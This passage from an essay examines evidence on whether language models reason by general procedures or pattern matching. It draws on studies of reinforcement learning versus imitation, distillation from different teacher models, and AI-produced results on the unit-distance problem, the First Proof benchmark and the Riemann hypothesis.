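The classifier transferred well from science questions but poorly from yes/no questions. The best average also depends heavily on one strange result. The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Llama's own accuracy on BoolQ was 83.8%, even with worked examples in the prompt. Without BoolQ, the average falls to 76.8%, and the lead over the linear probe shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2. Some feature of the yes/no format may explain the 96.9% better than a shared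 sign of valid reasoning does.

The classifier also judged answers that Damirchi and colleagues supplied, and they leave chains written by Llama itself to future work. Many of the questions depend more on knowledge than on a series of steps. A model that only recognised statements as true or familiar could produce a signal that carries over between such tasks, and one would expect the same signal from approximate retrieval. The results are therefore evidence that right answers have something in common inside the network, but not that one procedure produced them.

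### Pattern matching in people

Pattern matching in a model would be weaker evidence against general ability if people relied on it too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. 79% of people correctly chose the ending in which the coffee gets colder rather than warmer. When stew replaced the coffee on the table, fewer than 1% chose colder.

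People chose the right ending 71% of the time overall. A second group, which saw the same scenarios twice, tended to repeat its mistakes, so people were not just guessing. Models also did poorly on many of the same scenarios. Across kinds of scenario, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, preferred the right ending. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

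Some of the supposed errors may be sensible interpretations. In a story that mentions both stew and a stove, someone is usually heating the stew, so a reader may assume that it is on the stove despite the first sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely ending. But the reader's assumption depends on familiar situations, so the example still shows that people don't apply a rule about heat regardless of content.

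Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause of the resemblance inside the models by studying attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to changes that affect the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and others to changes that do not, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. When they switched off heads of the second kind in Gemma, its answers soon became much less like people's. Switching off heads of the first kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. Gemma thus had some abstract representations, but these did not make its answers resemble people's.

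This is better evidence about human-like answers than about the models' best reasoning. The prompt asked for only a word or phrase, and for open models the researchers measured the model's preference for each ending directly, without having it write a chain. The strongest models also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right ending 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average. The researchers did not examine these models' internal mechanisms. They suspect the models have learned patterns better suited to the task rather than more abstract ones, but a more general procedure could also explain the higher scores.

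People can notice such a mistake when they stop to think, and writing a chain might let a model do the same. Content does seem to influence DeepSeek-R1's chains, since they helped to predict which scenarios people found difficult. A more direct test would be to give a model the coffee and stew scenarios both with and without a chain. If writing a chain removed the difference between them, the model would probably be applying a rule about where the pot is. If the difference remained, the chain would probably be following the same familiar associations as the quick answer.

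## Transfer to new kinds of task and to unsolved problems

A model with a general procedure should do well on kinds of task it has never practised, and perhaps on problems that nobody has solved. There is now direct evidence on both. The argument from consistency also depends on whether orderly chains predicted the successes.

### From mathematics to other fields

Training on mathematics can improve a model's programming. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia used reinforcement learning on two models, rewarding them only for right answers to mathematics problems. The models' scores on a programming test also rose by about 6 percentage points. Both models had already been trained on reasoning chains about code, so the mathematics training may have strengthened an existing skill instead of transferring a new one.

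Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little in other fields. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved its results in other fields, while imitating written solutions often made them worse. Imitation also changed the model's internal states and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

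Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Under the new rule, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. The gain is small, and reinforcement learning built on some earlier imitation, which the model needed to learn the answer format.

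A likely reason for the contrast is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to produce text it would not have written. Both methods can produce long, orderly chains, so a reader who saw only the chains would have had little basis for predicting which model would cope with another field.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning could improve a model by teaching it new methods or by making it use its existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared trained models with their base models using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when *k* was large.

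An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has an 80% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40. Its pass@1 rises from 16% to 48% because it is more reliable on the problems it can solve, but its pass@100 falls from 80% to 60% because it can solve fewer problems.

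Pass@*k* also rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. When they counted an attempt only if its chain was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every *k*. Another model checked the chains, so the result depends on its judgement.

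In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* offers a way to reconcile these results. In its experiments, which used fully controlled data, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the practice problems were just beyond its current ability, but mostly improved reliability when the model could already solve them. These experiments used small or medium-sized open models from 2025. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading companies' models because those companies publish too little about their training.

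### Chains that are easy to learn and chains that teach well

How well imitation generalises can also depend on which model produced the chains. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to an updated DeepSeek-R1 and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They kept only the chains that ended in the right answer, then trained four base models on each collection separately. Both collections covered the same problems, so they differed only in their chains.

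During training, the models seemed to learn better from R1. The usual measure of progress is the training loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The loss fell to 0.2–0.3 on R1's chains but only to about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. At a loss of 0.25, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 78%, compared with 55% at a loss of 0.6. However, training on gpt-oss's chains gave better results on new problems. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems.

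| Base model | Trained on R1's chains | Trained on gpt-oss's chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

On MATH500, the easiest set, the three Qwen models scored at least 95% and did about equally well with either teacher. On the much harder BeyondAIME, the models trained on gpt-oss's chains scored 7 to 8 points higher.

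The loss measures how well a model predicts the text of its training chains, not how many of the training problems it can solve. The study does not report that number. R1's chains contain more routine text, such as simple sums, which is easy to predict and lowers the average loss. The two losses were much closer on words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "perhaps" or "thus".

To compare the chains' structure, the researchers had another model label each step in 100 chains from each teacher. R1 proposed a new idea in 33% of its steps and gpt-oss in 23%. R1 followed 53% of its proposals directly with another proposal, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Models trained on R1's chains also tended to move from one proposal straight to the next. One of them, working on a problem about a parabola rotated by 60 degrees, proposed four ideas in a row without developing any of them.

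Li, Xi and colleagues then deleted a random 10% of the steps from every training chain and retrained the models from scratch. Accuracy fell considerably for models trained on gpt-oss's chains, but hardly at all for those trained on R1's, and on some tests it rose. Deleting a tenth of the steps usually removes a result that later steps need if the chain is a tight derivation, but often doesn't if the chain is full of abandoned ideas.

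Removing the R1 chains with the most branching words raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 3.6 points, whereas removing the longest fifth lowered it by 3 to 6.5 points, so length was not the problem. But even the best filter closed less than half of Qwen3-8B's gap between the two teachers, so repeated branching explains only part of that gap.

The training run that looked neater, judging by its loss, therefore generalised worse. The chains that worked better as training data were harder to predict but more direct, and their steps depended more on one another. This is a reason to doubt that smooth, predictable text is a sign of a general method, but not to distrust every kind of order in a chain. All five tests were in mathematics, so the study shows transfer to new problems but not to new fields.

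### The unit-distance problem

A model cannot have stored the answer to a problem that has no known solution. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance. With a spacing of 1/5, each inner point has 12, because 25 is a sum of two squares in 12 ways, counting order and signs (3² + 4², 5² + 0² and so on). Still finer grids can give more, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the number of pairs would never exceed *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

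An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It proved that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many *n*, there is an arrangement with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. Erdős's grid consists of numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, using the same set of prime numbers throughout. Earlier work in number theory guarantees that suitable systems exist.

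OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, with no training specifically for mathematics and no special search software. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the proof in one go, and that people then used Codex, another OpenAI model, to improve the presentation. These nine mathematicians checked, shortened and generalised the argument. One of them, Will Sawin of Princeton, saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many, and separately showed that δ can be 0.014. An AI system described in *Beyond the Library* (2026) later translated the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, which take two older results as given.

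Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the reasoning chain and that anyone could look at it, but the magazine notes that the release is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with Codex. The summary can't show how orderly the original chain was, because any order in it may have come from the rewriting.

The mathematicians' reports don't suggest that the chain was orderly throughout. Arul Shankar writes that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, ran quickly through a vast range of ideas, and worked methodically only once it had reached the crucial one. He doesn't specify which version of the chain he read. If his description holds for the original, the model branched a great deal before settling into deduction. Such branching hurt the small models trained on R1's chains, but it may be useful on a research problem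 if the model can recognise a good idea and follow it through.

The proof's ingredients were mostly in the literature. Victor Wang thinks the reasoning chain indicates that the model used papers by three number theorists, whom its proof did not properly credit. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that this proof would need only a fairly short series, starting with "look for a counterexample". Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. The result looks more like a new combination of known steps than a wholly new kind of step. It is still much further from the training data than a school problem with its numbers changed, and experts had missed the combination for 80 years.

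OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced this success, but the success does not show how often the model failed. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 300 open problems would have a 95% chance of solving at least one. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing, but that does not show how they did on the rest of the collection. Wood also points out that the result leaves out every time an AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

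### First Proof

The First Proof project avoids this kind of selection by publishing failures along with successes. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used ten problems that mathematicians contributed from their own research and had solved but not published. According to *Nature*, it was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

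The organisers ran four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help during the runs. Thirty experts then reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. On two more, the best attempt needed major repairs, and on a problem in metric geometry no system made substantial progress.

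Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro correctly solved four or five of ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but could consult others, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck, so its score doesn't measure any one model's reasoning chain. Ten problems are also too few to give a precise estimate, since a score of 6 is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

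The organisers had discarded two candidate problems whose answers followed quickly from the literature, and several strong models had failed on all ten in short preliminary runs. The problems were therefore harder for AI than an ordinary sample would be. The systems also used models available in May 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

The solutions contain evidence for both sides of the dispute about retrieval. On a problem about stochastic differential equations, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. On a problem in discrete geometry, three systems succeeded by adapting the problem contributor's previously published proof of a similar result. Some of their solutions copied its labels B, T, D and H without citing it.

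The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions often worked out the routine parts in detail but passed over the hardest step, sometimes remarking that it followed from "standard arguments". Such a chain of reasoning may look coherent on almost every line and still not prove the result. Scoring it by the share of sound steps could give a high score, because the missing step is only one of many.

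Abouzaid and colleagues published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs, which is far more than is available for the other two results in this section. But the systems relied on commercial models whose developers withhold raw reasoning chains, so the logs probably do not contain the full reasoning.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes the distribution of prime numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to solve the problem but had produced a different, smaller result. Other failures may have gone unreported.

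The proof followed on 20 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, guided the approach but said Claude far outpaced him towards the end. The work was therefore a collaboration, unlike the unit-distance proof, and outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the direction came from Alpöge.

According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof was written in Lean and came with a four-page note but no paper. The Lean proof was 17 million lines long. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day because the hypothesis was stated correctly, the code compiled, it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein found that it depended only on Lean's three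 standard axioms.

People have been slower to understand the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. The hypothesis is nevertheless proved, because the Lean code contains the complete argument. Mathematicians' confidence in it does not depend on how Claude's reasoning chains look, since the chains were not part of the release.

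| Result | The model's part | What people and checkers added | What is public of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance problem | A complete proof in one go | Checking, simplification and a later Lean version | A rewritten summary |
| First Proof | Solutions with no human help | Problems, expert grading and, in three systems, extra software | Logs, probably without raw chains |
| Riemann hypothesis | Most of the final stretch, by Alpöge's account | Alpöge's guidance and Lean's checks | None with the proof |

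### A correct proof as evidence

These results show that models can do more than repeat stored answers, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture for a model to memorise. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval can still explain where the pieces of a proof come from, but a model also has to choose the pieces, meet the conditions of each theorem and fit them together. A retrieval process that does all this reliably enough to settle open problems is hard to distinguish from a general procedure, at least within mathematics.

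This doesn't show that consistent chains were the sign of this ability. Testing that would require scoring the chains of successful and failed attempts without knowing which was which, then checking whether the scores predicted success. For the two famous problems, outsiders have neither the raw chains nor a full record of the failures. First Proof does include failed attempts, and the referees' remarks suggest that these came with plenty of orderly text.

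OpenAI argues that a long proof works only if the reasoning holds together from beginning to end. On this view, a correct proof is itself a consistent chain, so the missing raw text hardly matters. The argument has considerable merit because small errors add up over many steps. A correct long proof is therefore evidence of very reliable steps, an ability to find and repair errors, or a great many attempts.

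However, the proof is distinct from the chain that led to it. Shankar's description suggests that a messy search can end in a flawless proof, and a false proof can also follow from a tidy chain. The reply also depends on someone having verified the proof, and nobody can apply such strict checks to most of the chains that users see.

Checkers may also help to produce the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell both attribute some of the success of current systems to ordinary software that guides and verifies their output. When Lean rejects a step, a model can try another, so the final proof is consistent partly because Lean has removed the inconsistent steps. Bubeck says that the unit-distance proof did not use Lean, so it is better evidence of what a model can do with its reasoning chain alone.

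OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, but a mathematical proof is weak evidence for it. Most of the open models that Huan and colleagues tested had improved at mathematics without improving much elsewhere, and few medical questions come with a program that can check every step of the answer.
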